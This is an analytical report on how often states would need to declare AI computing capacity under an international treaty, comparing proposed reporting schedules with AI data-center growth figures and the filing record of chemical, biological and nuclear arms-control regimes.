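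Wasil and colleagues offer a principle that could lead to a schedule. They want warning to be early, meaning that other countries detect a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage. The IAEA uses similar reasoning when it matches the timing of inspections to the time needed to make a bomb. Applying the principle to AI would require an estimate of how long a secret project needs to gain an important lead, which the paper doesn't include.

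Another of the ten methods depends on a recent inventory. Governments would search customs data for imports of chips far beyond what a region's declared data centers need. If the inventory were a year old, a lawful data center that had opened since could make the region's imports look suspicious. Investigators would waste time on it and might start to dismiss real warnings.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that owners register their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and that each sale require an update with the new owner and location. A sale is a good trigger because it normally leaves a contract and an invoice, and both parties know about it. However, a company can move chips between its own data centers without selling them. The paper proposes that inspectors look for a random sample of the registered chips at each site.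 If visits are too infrequent to catch chips being moved, it suggests cameras and perimeter controls.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that advocates halting the development of superintelligent AI, summarized that paper in 2026. MIRI's *Summary* also relies on inspectors and cameras, and it gives no interval for states' own reports.

### Declaring what the chips were used for

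*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "declared compute" in a different sense. A state would report what its large data centers had been doing, including the models, data and code involved. Verifiers would check that each report was accurate and that the reported work accounted for all the capacity of the known data centers.

A data center with 5,000 chips has 10.8 million chip-hours to account for over a 90-day quarter (5,000 × 90 × 24). If its declared work and verified idle time add up to 9.72 million, then 1.08 million chip-hours are missing, as much as 500 chips could supply by running for the whole quarter.

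This kind of account has to cover every hour, while a chip register describes a single day. A state that logged its chips' work continuously could report quarterly or yearly without leaving gaps in the record, though yearly reports would leave violations hidden for longer. The summary of the paper by Baker and colleagues doesn't set an interval. It limits the scope to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so a quarterly report would often arrive while such a project was still running.

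*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, has the most direct discussion of timing. They point out that the inspecting country wants short delays, because a violation can continue until someone finds it, while the inspected country may want longer ones, because withholding sensitive data for a time eases its security worries. Both might still accept a fast schedule, since frequent exchanges can make cooperation more stable. Their discussion of timing doesn't give a number of days.

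A technique they describe, cryptographic commitment, could narrow this disagreement. A state hands over a short code computed from its records. The code does not reveal the records, but if the state alters them later, they will no longer match it. A state could send a code every day and open the records once a year. This would prevent it from rewriting the records without detection after others became suspicious. It would not give anyone an earlier warning, because the records could still be a year old when the other side read them.

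For the hardware, Harack and colleagues suggest intensive inspections at the start and occasional visits afterward. Inspectors would return when the state asked to replace or upgrade equipment, when another country challenged it, or at random. The request to change equipment would work much like the CWC's notice before a change at a Schedule 1 facility, except that Harack and colleagues don't specify how far in advance the state must make it.

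### MIRI's 90-day register

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, each state would submit its first register of chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days. Each state would also give at least 14 days' notice before transferring AI chips, whether within the country or across a border, and report every training run above 10²² operations before it began. The treaty's technical body would have to approve each transfer, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each reported training run.

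These rules would cover far more activity than the American draft. Their threshold for clusters is 16 H100-equivalents, about 1/6,300 of the American figure, and their threshold for training runs is 1/10,000 of the American one. Lower thresholds cover more owners and lead to more frequent changes, so the work of keeping a 90-day register would depend heavily on where negotiators set them.

The quarterly register also serves as a check on the transfer notices. Suppose a state's register lists 40,000 chips on 1 January. During the next three months, it gives notice of 6,000 chips arriving and 1,500 leaving, and inspectors certify the destruction of 500. The next register should list:

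40,000 + 6,000 − 1,500 − 500 = 44,000 chips

If the declaration lists 43,200 chips instead of 44,000, the technical body has to find out what happened to the other 800. If they are H100s, they would be enough for 50 clusters at the treaty's threshold. The cause might be a clerical error, but the state would have to explain the difference within a few months of the loss. It couldn't simply say that the chips had broken, because the draft counts chips as working until the technical body certifies that they no longer exist.

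The 14-day notice is hard to apply because the draft doesn't specify whether moving a rack of servers to another hall or swapping a single failed chip counts as a transfer. If both count, a large operator could have to send notices constantly, but if neither does, chips could move around inside a site without anyone outside knowing until the next register. The draft allows emergency transfers for safety or security without the full notice, but the state must then report them as soon as practicable.

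Scher and colleagues also considered staggering the first declarations. In their example, states would declare and centralize data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. Verifiers could then start with the sites that are easiest to find, but states would have more opportunities to hide smaller clusters before having to declare them.

The commentary on the register cites precedents for declaring military assets, such as the lists of warships under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, but doesn't explain the choice of 90 days. The draft does explain why the treaty itself would be reviewed every three years, compared with every five under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on the grounds that AI tends to change rapidly.

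The draft would also let the head of the technical body immediately lower the size threshold above which states must declare clusters, if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. By contrast, the Additional Protocol's equipment list has never been revised.

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues sketch how the United States and China might work up to such a treaty. Early on, the two countries would exchange confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of data centers. They would also warn each other before major training runs. Scher and colleagues present this as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

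### Agreement on a quarter, without a calculation behind it

The American draft, MIRI's register and the Additional Protocol's export reports all use an interval of about three months. This overlap is only weak evidence that a quarter is right for AI. Many companies already prepare accounts every quarter, so it may be a natural choice for anyone drafting a rule. Neither BIS nor Scher and colleagues based the interval on how fast data centers change or how long a violation would take.

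Both plans also require information about the future, one through a six-month forecast and the other through advance notices. Their drafters seem to have thought a quarterly report alone would be too slow for the largest projects. The EU's two-week rule is consistent with that view, since it can apply before a training run ends.

No government action in 2026 has replaced the American schedule. BIS withdrew its chip-export rule in March, and in November the UN Secretary-General called for a framework that governments have yet to write. The table therefore lists two laws, one abandoned rule and several research proposals.

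| Source of the schedule | What companies or states report | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing they will | In force |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | IT power, energy use and other data for sites of at least 500 kilowatts | Yearly, by 15 May | In force |
| US draft rule of 2024 | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations and new clusters above about 101,000 H100-equivalents | Quarterly, with a six-month forecast | Abandoned after the underlying order was revoked |
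| Scher and colleagues, full treaty | All AI chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Every 90 days, plus 14 days' notice of transfers | Research proposal |
| Scher and colleagues, early stage | Major AI systems and data-center capacities | Yearly, plus notice of major training runs | Hypothetical scenario |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Owners and locations of AI chips | At each sale | Research proposal |
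| Wasil and colleagues | Chip inventories | No interval stated | Research proposal |
| Baker and colleagues | Work done on large amounts of compute | No interval in the summary | Research proposal |
| Harack and colleagues | Records of computing, and changes to hardware | No interval in the discussion of timing | Research proposal |

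## How fast AI data centers change, and how old each schedule's information would be

The faster data centers grow, the sooner a declaration of compute goes out of date. The most detailed public figures on this growth come from Epoch AI, which works out the size of large AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements.

### The largest sites in late 2026

In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. These were the five largest:

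| Site | Chip owner | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Companies plan much larger data centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects 2,263 megawatts in 2028 for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, 1,925 for New Carlisle and 1,750 for OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico. That ranking, dated 6 November, puts New Carlisle first and lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Later that month, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts.

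These estimates have wide margins of error. Epoch AI expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts probably has between 714 and 1,400. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, allows a rough check. It puts the chips installed at the company's two Colossus sites at about 1.0 gigawatt on 31 March 2026, while Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites add up to 830 megawatts a week later. SpaceX counts installed chips and Epoch AI counts what a site can run, but the gap is within the margin of error.

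Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest single AI data center has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since August 2024, which means it doubles every seven months. The trend rests on only ten observations. When Epoch AI varied the data at random to reflect the errors in it, the growth factor ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 a year.

The record for IT power has risen more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more work per watt. Over a longer period, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI supercomputers*, the number of chips in the leading systems and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6 times a year. The number of chips therefore doubled only about every 18 months.

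### Buildings take a year or more, chips take weeks

The layers of a data center change at different speeds, and the building changes slowest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power (including cooling), counting sites that were still unfinished. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a 100-megawatt data center online on empty land. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days after the roof is complete for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network.

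Colossus 2 is near the fast end of AI data center construction. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers began clearing land on 28 February 2025, and the first 278,000 H100-equivalents were running by 19 October, 233 days later. The site passed one gigawatt of total power between April and June 2026, 13 to 16 months after clearing began.

Chips go in much faster once the power and cooling are ready. NVIDIA (2024) reported that training at the first Colossus site started 19 days after the first rack arrived. At Colossus 2, SpaceX says it brought a second cluster of 110,000 chips online in 64 days. That cluster added 278,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times the capacity of the world's largest site in September 2024.

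The user of a site can change even faster. In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the capacity of Colossus 1. A declaration that named xAI as the user would have become wrong within weeks, even though no chips had to move.

### Colossus 1 by date

Colossus 1 is the best-documented case of a fast build. xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired, put it in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis. The dates and capacities below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

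| Date | Event | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | Construction starts | 0 |
| 11 August 2024 | First chips running | 25,000 |
| 2 September 2024 | First full cluster | 100,000 |
| 17 February 2025 | Second expansion complete | 200,000 |
| 22 July 2025 | 30,000 newer chips added | 276,000 |
| 17 September 2025 | Some chillers removed | 209,000 |
| 7 November 2025 | Capacity restored | 276,000 |

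Fortune (2024) reported that the cluster came online over the Labor Day weekend, and quoted Elon Musk's figure of 122 days from start to finish. Counting back 122 days from 2 September gives a start date of 3 May, nine days after Epoch AI's date for the first visible work.

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the company doubled the site to 200,000 chips in 92 days, after the initial 122-day build. Those periods add up to 214 days, but the timeline on the same page runs for 276 days, from May 2024 to February 2025, which leaves about two months unaccounted for. NVIDIA said on 28 October 2024 that the doubling was in progress, so the 92 days probably leave out some of the preparation. By Epoch AI's dates, 168 days passed between the first 100,000 chips and the second 100,000. The calculations below use Epoch AI's dates because the date the chips start running matters more for a declaration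 than how long installation took.

### When each schedule would have revealed it

Suppose a treaty on AI compute had been in force in 2024, with deadlines copied from the older treaties and a threshold low enough to cover the first 25,000 chips. Suppose also that the government filed on the last day allowed, and that each report described the site on the last day of its period. For comparison, the table includes a monthly report due after 15 days, which none of the older treaties requires.

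| Deadline copied | First filing to reveal the chips | Days from 2 September 2024 | Capacity reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days' notice (CWC Schedule 1, original Code 3.1) | 13 February 2024 | 202 before | Planned only |
| Five days' notice (CWC) | 6 August 2024 | 27 before | Planned only |
| Monthly, within 15 days | 15 September 2024 | 13 after | 25,000 |
| Yearly forecast (CWC) | 1 November 2024 | 60 after | 100,000, with 200,000 planned |
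| Quarterly, within 60 days (Additional Protocol exports) | 29 November 2024 | 88 after | 100,000 |
| Yearly report (CWC) | 31 March 2025 | 210 after | 100,000 |
| Yearly return (BWC) | 15 April 2025 | 225 after | 100,000 |
| Yearly update (Additional Protocol) | 15 May 2025 | 255 after | 100,000 |

The site had doubled before any of the three yearly reports would have been filed, so the figure in each would already have been half the true one.

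The previous CWC-style forecast, due on 1 November 2023, would almost certainly have missed Colossus, because work on the site was almost six months away and xAI was only a few months old. The November 2024 forecast would have done much better, because it would have included a current description of the site as well as the plan for the next year.

The 180-day notice has the opposite problem, since xAI would have had to give it 71 days before construction began. The company converted the factory and switched on the first chips in less than 180 days. A company in that position would have to declare a project it had barely decided on, or finish the building and leave the chips switched off until the notice period ended. Negotiators might want that delay, but the rule would be much more burdensome for a data center than for a chemical laboratory or a nuclear plant.

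Under any of these schedules, a cluster could have gone undeclared because it was below the reporting threshold. BIS's draft rule covered clusters above about 101,000 H100-equivalents, so if the first cluster had exactly 100,000 H100s, it was about 1% too small to report.

The longest gap comes after the first report. On 14 May 2026, one day before the next update on the Additional Protocol's timetable, the latest declaration would still have given the figures for 31 December 2024, which were 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 and none at Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites had about 832,000 on 14 May, more than eight times as many.

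### How far the declared figure falls behind

Colossus could be an unusual case, so it helps to calculate what happens at the general rate of growth. If capacity doubles at a steady pace, the gap depends only on how old the information is:

true capacity ÷ declared capacity = 2^(age ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of seven months, or about 213 days, information that is 213 days old understates capacity by a factor of two, and information that is 426 days old by a factor of four. For a yearly report with a 90-day lag, the age runs from 90 to 455 days:

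just after filing: 2^(90 ÷ 213) ≈ 1.3

just before the next filing: 2^(455 ÷ 213) ≈ 4.4

The next table repeats the calculation for each schedule and for two slower rates. Ten months is the doubling time for record IT power and matches the low end of Epoch AI's range for compute. Eighteen months is roughly the historical doubling time for the number of chips in the leading systems.

| Schedule | Age in days | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 10 months | Doubling in 18 months |
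|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly, 90-day lag (CWC) | 90–455 | 1.3–4.4 | 1.2–2.8 | 1.1–1.8 |
| Yearly, by 15 April (BWC) | 105–470 | 1.4–4.6 | 1.3–2.9 | 1.1–1.8 |
| Yearly, by 15 May (Additional Protocol) | 135–500 | 1.6–5.1 | 1.4–3.1 | 1.2–1.9 |
| Quarterly, 60-day lag | 60–152 | 1.2–1.6 | 1.1–1.4 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Monthly, 15-day lag | 15–46 | 1.05–1.16 | 1.03–1.11 | 1.02–1.06 |

Capacity could also grow faster. If it grew by a factor of 5.1 a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, it would be nine times the figure in a yearly update due on 15 May just before the next update arrived.

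Moving from yearly to quarterly reports brings the biggest improvement. If capacity doubles every seven months, the largest possible error falls from a factor of 4.4 to 1.6, while moving from quarterly to monthly reports reduces it only to 1.16. If capacity doubled every 18 months, a yearly report would always be out by less than a factor of two, and the case for more frequent reports would be fairly weak. A treaty that counted chips could probably manage with less frequent reports than one that counted H100-equivalents, because the number of chips grows more slowly, but its figures would leave out the improvement in each chip.

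Whether an error of this size is tolerable depends on what other estimates are available. For sites that have never held the record, Epoch AI expects its own estimates of compute to be within a factor of 1.5 about 80% of the time. At the seven-month rate, a declaration is off by a factor of 1.5 once it is 125 days old. A yearly report with a 90-day lag would reach that age 35 days after filing, and one filed on 15 May would already be older than that. After 125 days, an outsider with satellite images could often give a more accurate figure for a site's total capacity than the government's latest declaration. The declaration would still contain details that images don't show, such as serial numbers and exact chip types.

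The formula also works in reverse. If negotiators decide that the declared figure should never be out by more than a factor *r*, they need:

*L* + *T* ≤ doubling time × log₂(*r*)

For *r* = 1.5 and a doubling time of seven months, *L* + *T* can be at most 125 days. A quarterly report would meet this limit if governments filed within about 33 days. With a doubling time of ten months, the limit is 178 days, and governments could take 86 days to file. A yearly report can't meet the limit at either rate. The limit resembles the IAEA's rule for inspections, but it is based on growth rather than the time needed to build a weapon.

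### Single sites grow in steps

The formula assumes smooth growth, but no real site grows smoothly. Colossus 1 stayed at about 276,000 H100-equivalents from November 2025 until at least mid-June 2026. A declaration of its capacity on 31 December 2025 would have stayed correct for more than five months, and quarterly updates would have repeated the same figure.

Colossus 2 doubled from 556,000 to 1,112,000 H100-equivalents in the 70 days to 15 June 2026, while the trend predicts growth by a factor of about 1.3 over that period. If the second cluster was already in place on 31 March, as SpaceX's figure for that date suggests, a quarterly report for 31 March would have listed 556,000. The next report, describing 30 June, would have been due on 29 August. The true figure would therefore have been twice the declared one for 75 days, compared with the factor of 1.6 in the table. Monthly reports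 would have cut this to 30 days, but the error would have been just as large. Only an event-driven notice would have kept the declaration accurate throughout.

Capacity can also fall. In September 2025, Colossus 1 dropped to 209,000 H100-equivalents when xAI removed some of its chillers, and it recovered within two months. The chips probably stayed in place. A quarterly declaration for 30 September would have listed 209,000 if the treaty counted usable capacity, or 276,000 if it counted installed chips. Either figure would have looked like an increase, because the 30 June declaration would have listed 200,000. Monthly declarations of usable capacity would have shown the drop, but a yearly declaration would have missed it under either definition.

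The record for the largest AI data center may now also stop rising for a while. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when larger projects should bring the record back to its trend.

### A record is not a national total

A government would declare all its sites, and their combined capacity may grow at a different rate from that of the largest site. Worldwide, the two rates happen to match. A January 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. A summary of that finding, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives the growth since 2022 as 3.3 times a year, with a range of 2.7 to 4.1. This estimate is based on company accounts and chip sales, so it doesn't depend on Epoch AI having found the right buildings.

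The United States had about 75% of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. The American total covers so many sites that the step increases at individual sites should largely average out, and it probably grows at close to the world rate. The table of ratios is therefore a reasonable guide to an American declaration.

Every site that has held the record since August 2024 is American, so the record is a poor guide to growth in most other countries. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. In a country with only a few large sites, one opening can greatly increase the national total. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates would go from nothing to about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December, and to 2 million by January 2028. If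 such a site opens in January, a yearly declaration on the Additional Protocol's timetable could leave it out for 16 months.

### What forecasts and satellite images can fill in

A CWC-style forecast could cover some of these gaps, since companies plan large data centers well ahead. Epoch AI's predictions give an idea of how reliable such a forecast might be. In November 2025, it expected Colossus 2 to reach one gigawatt of total power in February 2026 and Meta's Prometheus to do so in May. Colossus 2 was at least two months late. Prometheus had still not reached one gigawatt in late November, even with Epoch AI's higher allowance for cooling and other overheads.

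The June 2026 projections were also only partly accurate. Stargate Abilene was due to reach about 1 million H100-equivalents on 1 November, and late that month Epoch AI put it at 1,019,000. Prometheus was due to reach the same level in October but had only 770,000. A site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was supposed to have 990,000 by mid-November but wasn't among the five largest.

Operators know their own plans better than outsiders do, but they can be too optimistic. xAI projected that Colossus 2 would reach one gigawatt in 12 months, but it took more than 13.

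Even so, a forecast that proves too high can be much more useful than a year-old figure that was accurate at the time. By Epoch AI's dates, Prometheus had between 92,000 and 410,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. As an estimate of its capacity in late November 2026, that 2025 figure would have been too low by a factor of about two to eight, depending on where in the range it fell. The June projection was too high by a factor of only 1.3.

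Satellite images help because they don't depend on the operator. Low-resolution images are available about every three days and show land clearing and new buildings. Sharper images are available less regularly, but they show the cooling equipment that Epoch AI uses to estimate IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that a modern AI site also needs backup generators and usually a substation, so it is hard to mistake for a warehouse. Epoch AI found an Amazon site in Mississippi by searching a county for freshly cleared land, then matching the buildings to those at an Amazon data center in Indiana.

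Epoch AI's database is incomplete. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find and could together hold a great deal of capacity. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Many permits aren't online, especially outside the United States. Epoch AI's estimates can also be far off. It first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a building at Fairwater Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for the building's size, because it had misidentified the cooling equipment.

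### The best reply for yearly declarations

Defenders of a yearly schedule can argue that the calculation above measures the wrong thing, because a government worried about a rival's AI program mainly wants to know where the large sites are. A large site is visible long before it runs. If states had to declare sites under construction as well as working ones, a yearly report would reveal most large sites before they started running. Governments could then use satellite images and permits to track the known sites between reports.

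The condition for this to work is simple. A report reveals a site before it starts running, whatever the date on which work began, if:

construction time > *L* + *T*

On the CWC's timetable, *L* + *T* is 455 days, or about 15 months. A site that takes two years to build, which is SpaceX's industry benchmark, passes easily. Most gigawatt projects would also pass if they opened only when complete, but in practice they open in stages.

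Yearly reports would reveal the fastest builds only after their chips were running. Work on Colossus 2 began in February 2025, so it would first have appeared in a yearly report on 31 March 2026, 163 days after its first cluster was running. A quarterly report with a 60-day lag would have revealed the construction on 30 May 2025, 142 days before the chips started. Even a quarterly report would have been too late for Colossus 1, arriving on 29 August 2024, after the first 25,000 chips were running and four days before the full 100,000 were. These are the two fastest cases on record, and a yearly schedule might be acceptable if they remain exceptions. But a government trying to build quickly and secretly would have good reason to copy them, especially by using an existing factory, which avoids the months when cleared land and a roof going up are visible from above.

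The argument is also much stronger for buildings than for the chips inside them. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site will grow from 199,000 H100-equivalents to 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028, while its IT power rises only from 237 to 395 megawatts. With today's mix of chips, 395 megawatts would support about 332,000 H100-equivalents. The other 572,000 would come from newer chips, and a satellite image can't show which chips are in the racks.

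## Do states file on time?

The ages and ratios in the last section assume that every government files on the deadline. Under the CWC, about three-quarters meet it. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) lists 66 states that had activities to declare and met the deadline of 31 March 2026, plus six that sent nil declarations. A year earlier, 69 such states with activities to declare met the deadline and 21 filed late, so the on-time rate for 2024 was 69 out of 90, or 77%. If 90 states also have activities to declare for 2025, the rate for that year will be 73%.

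### How late the late reports are

The OPCW publishes the date of each filing, which makes it possible to work out how long the 21 late reports on 2024 took.

| Days after the deadline | Number of states | States |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 6 | Belgium, Iraq, Ireland, Jordan, Latvia, Singapore |
| 8–30 | 4 | Denmark, Lithuania, Oman, Viet Nam |
| 31–90 | 5 | Bahrain, Ecuador, Guatemala, Nigeria, Tunisia |
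| More than 90 | 6 | Azerbaijan, Indonesia, Kuwait, Myanmar, Serbia, Turkmenistan |

The median delay was 35 days. Kuwait had the longest delay. It sent its report for 2024 on 30 March 2026, 364 days late and one day before its report for 2025 was due. By that day, the information in its previous yearly report was at least 820 days old, because that report could cover nothing later than 31 December 2023.

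Most of the late states had little for inspectors to look at. Six declared only national totals for Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals, and nine others had no plants handling scheduled chemicals above the thresholds. The other six did have such plants. Belgium, Ireland, Singapore and Denmark were between one and 16 days late, Serbia was 113 days late, and Kuwait was 364 days late.

The late filers also change from year to year. Seven of the 21, including Kuwait, met the next deadline, while ten states that had filed on time for 2024 were missing from the list for 2025. Some of the ten may have had nothing to declare.

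### What counts as on time

The OPCW counts a state's whole declaration as on time if the state files one part before the deadline, according to a footnote in its *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025). A government could send its Schedule 3 trade totals in March and its Schedule 2 plant data in July without being listed as late. This rule seems to have made no difference, at least for 2024, because the published dates show that all 69 states counted as on time sent every dated part by 31 March. However, some entries may be blank because a state had nothing to declare or because it left something out, and the dates can't distinguish between the two.

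The on-time rate also falls during the year as late declarations arrive. By 31 May 2024, 83 states had declared activities for 2023, and the OPCW put the share on time at 82%. By the end of December, five more states had filed late, and the rate was 77%. The calculation excludes states that file nothing. The OPCW wrote to eight states that had declared activities for 2022 but had not filed for 2023, asking whether they still had any. If all eight did, the on-time rate was 71%.

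A report can be filed too early to cover the whole year. Uzbekistan's report on 2024 is dated 5 December 2024. It counts as on time, although it couldn't have included anything that happened in the last 26 days of the year.

### Late filers since 1997

The OPCW's count of late filers goes back to the CWC's first year. It covers states with activities to declare and stops on 31 December of the year each report was due. A state that files after that date, as Kuwait did, doesn't appear in the yearly figure.

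| Years the reports describe | States late, year by year | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2006 | 20, 20, 32, 31, 36, 30, 48, 42, 26, 34 | 32 |
| 2007–2012 | 47, 34, 44, 38, 38, 39 | 40 |
| 2013–2018 | 22, 17, 14, 16, 16, 8 | 16 |
| 2019–2023 | 28, 22, 15, 17, 20 | 20 |

Late reports peaked at 48 for 2003 and reached a low of eight for 2018. The number rose to 28 for the 2019 reports, which were due in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, and has been at least ten every year since.

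On 27 November 2007, the OPCW's governing council adopted a decision on late declarations (EC-51/DEC.1). The council asked all states to meet the deadlines, and asked any that expected difficulties to warn the OPCW's staff as early as possible. It also told the staff to publicize the requirements at regional meetings. The decision led to the regular status reports that supply most of the figures here.

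The decision had no visible effect for more than five years. The first reports due after it covered 2007, and 47 states were late, one short of the record. The average number of late states over the next six years was higher than before. The number fell sharply only with the reports for 2013, and the OPCW's status report doesn't explain why. Years of reminders and training may have given national ministries enough experience to file on time, but the delay makes it hard to credit the decision alone.

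Few governments use the procedure for warning of difficulties with their reports. OPCW (2024) lists five that did so for their reports on 2022: Denmark, Ireland, Norway, Singapore and Ukraine. Only Ireland did so the following year. For 2024, only Denmark gave a warning, according to the edition of OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) covering January to May. The other 20 late states gave none by the deadline. In 2026, Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore gave warnings, and all three missed the deadline.

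### Forecasts are more punctual, because of who files them

States file their CWC forecasts on time much more often than their reports on past activity. For 2026, 37 states forecast activity at Schedule 2 or 3 sites, and 35 of them (95%) met the deadline of 1 November 2025. Türkiye was three days late and Belgium four. The rate was also 95% for the 2025 forecasts. A slightly smaller share of states filed their Schedule 1 forecasts for 2026 on time (21 of 24), and the other three were 11 to 34 days late. Only 40 states had any activity to forecast across the three schedules.

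The filing dates suggest that forecasts arrive on time more often because of which states file them, rather than because forecasts are easier to prepare. The 37 states that forecast Schedule 2 or 3 activity also had to report on 2024, and they were almost as punctual with those reports.

| Group | States reporting on 2024 | On time | Share on time | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that also forecast Schedule 2 or 3 activity for 2026 | 37 | 34 | 92% | 16 days |
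| All other states with activities to declare | 53 | 35 | 66% | 364 days |

The following spring, 34 of the 37 again met the deadline, all but Denmark, Iran and Singapore. So timeliness seems to depend mainly on the state, not on the type of declaration. A country with a large chemical industry usually has a ministry that deals with it all year and officials who expect inspectors, while a country that only imports some triethanolamine may have one official who looks at the forms each March.

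Countries with large AI data centers would probably behave more like the 37 than the 53. This is an inference, because no state has ever filed a compute declaration under a treaty. It rests mainly on the fact that a few countries hold most of the world's compute. The United States and China had about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, and both completed their chemical reports for 2024 before the deadline, China ten days early and the United States three days early.

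The chemical record may be a poor guide to how punctually states would declare AI data centers. The ministries that file chemical declarations have had nearly 30 years of practice, while an office for AI compute would be starting from nothing. Chemical companies also lose little when their government declares a plant, whereas a government that considers its AI capacity a military secret might file late on purpose. At a threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents, only a handful of states would have anything to declare, but MIRI's threshold of 16 would include a great many, some with no more staff than the slowest chemical filers. New hosts of large sites may also be less used to filing on time than the old industrial states. The United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI has a Stargate site under construction, filed its chemical report on 2024 on time but was not on the list for 2025.

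### Biological returns: more of them, still often late

The BWC's voluntary exchange has never had full participation. States have filed about 2,300 returns since 1987, or about 59 a year. The most in one year was 113, in 2024, from about 60% of the convention's parties. These figures come from a briefing by the head of the BWC's support unit, recorded in *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (United Nations, 2025), an automatic transcript.

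By mid-August 2025, the unit had received 102 returns for that year, 14 more than at the same point in 2024, and its chief expected a new record. Sixty-seven of the 102 had arrived by the 15 April deadline, and the other 35 came in the next four months. That means 66% of the states that had filed did so on time, but only about 35% of all the parties did. UNODA's *CBM Report Submissions* (2026), the public page for the exchange, lists the returns received so far for 2026, and late returns can still be added.

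The number of returns filed on time has risen from 39 in 2020. Some of that increase is probably a recovery, because the 2020 deadline fell early in the pandemic. But new states have also joined the exchange, with nine filing for the first time in the first eight months of 2025, compared with one in all of 2020.

Fewer states file regularly than one might infer from the yearly totals. Only 63 filed in each of the six years to 2025, and 35 have never filed. Anyone comparing returns across those years will find at least one missing for about two-thirds of the parties.

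### Nuclear declarations: few public figures

The Additional Protocol should generate more filings than either of the other regimes. IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with a Protocol in force on 30 June 2025. If each sent one update and four export reports a year, the IAEA would receive 720 regular filings. The true number is lower if states with no exports send nothing.

It is hard to tell from public sources how many of these declarations arrive late or never. The IAEA publishes a yearly Safeguards Statement, which gives its conclusions for groups of states and some background. The full Safeguards Implementation Report goes to the agency's board. The blog soldierofthepen (2025) describes the version on the agency's website as the public part of that report. The public material contains nothing like the OPCW's list of names and filing dates.

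Governments that see the full report don't give a figure for late declarations when they discuss it. The EU (2026) gave none in its June 2026 statement on the report for 2025. It noted that the IAEA had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity in 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 with a Protocol in force. The 63 are a poor guide to late filing, because the IAEA can take years to conclude that a state has no undeclared activity, even if the state files on time.

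The best-known gap is Iran's. Six deadlines for yearly updates have passed since Iran stopped applying the Protocol in February 2021. Iran has only ever applied its Protocol voluntarily, as IAEA (2025) explains, so it could stop without breaking a Protocol in force, and the updates are not, strictly speaking, late or missing.

### On time but incomplete

Declarations filed on time can still be wrong or incomplete, and this appears to be more common than lateness, judging by the CWC's trade figures. Governments reported 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between CWC members for 2023, according to OPCW (2025). Of these, 807 were above the declaration threshold, and in 567 of those (70%) the exporter's and importer's figures didn't match. The mismatches involved 89 states, one more than the 88 that declared any activity for that year.

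The reports also showed 124 states taking part in transfers of Schedule 3 chemicals. At least 36 of them had declared nothing and appeared only because a trading partner named them. Many of these may have handled amounts too small to declare, but others should presumably have filed.

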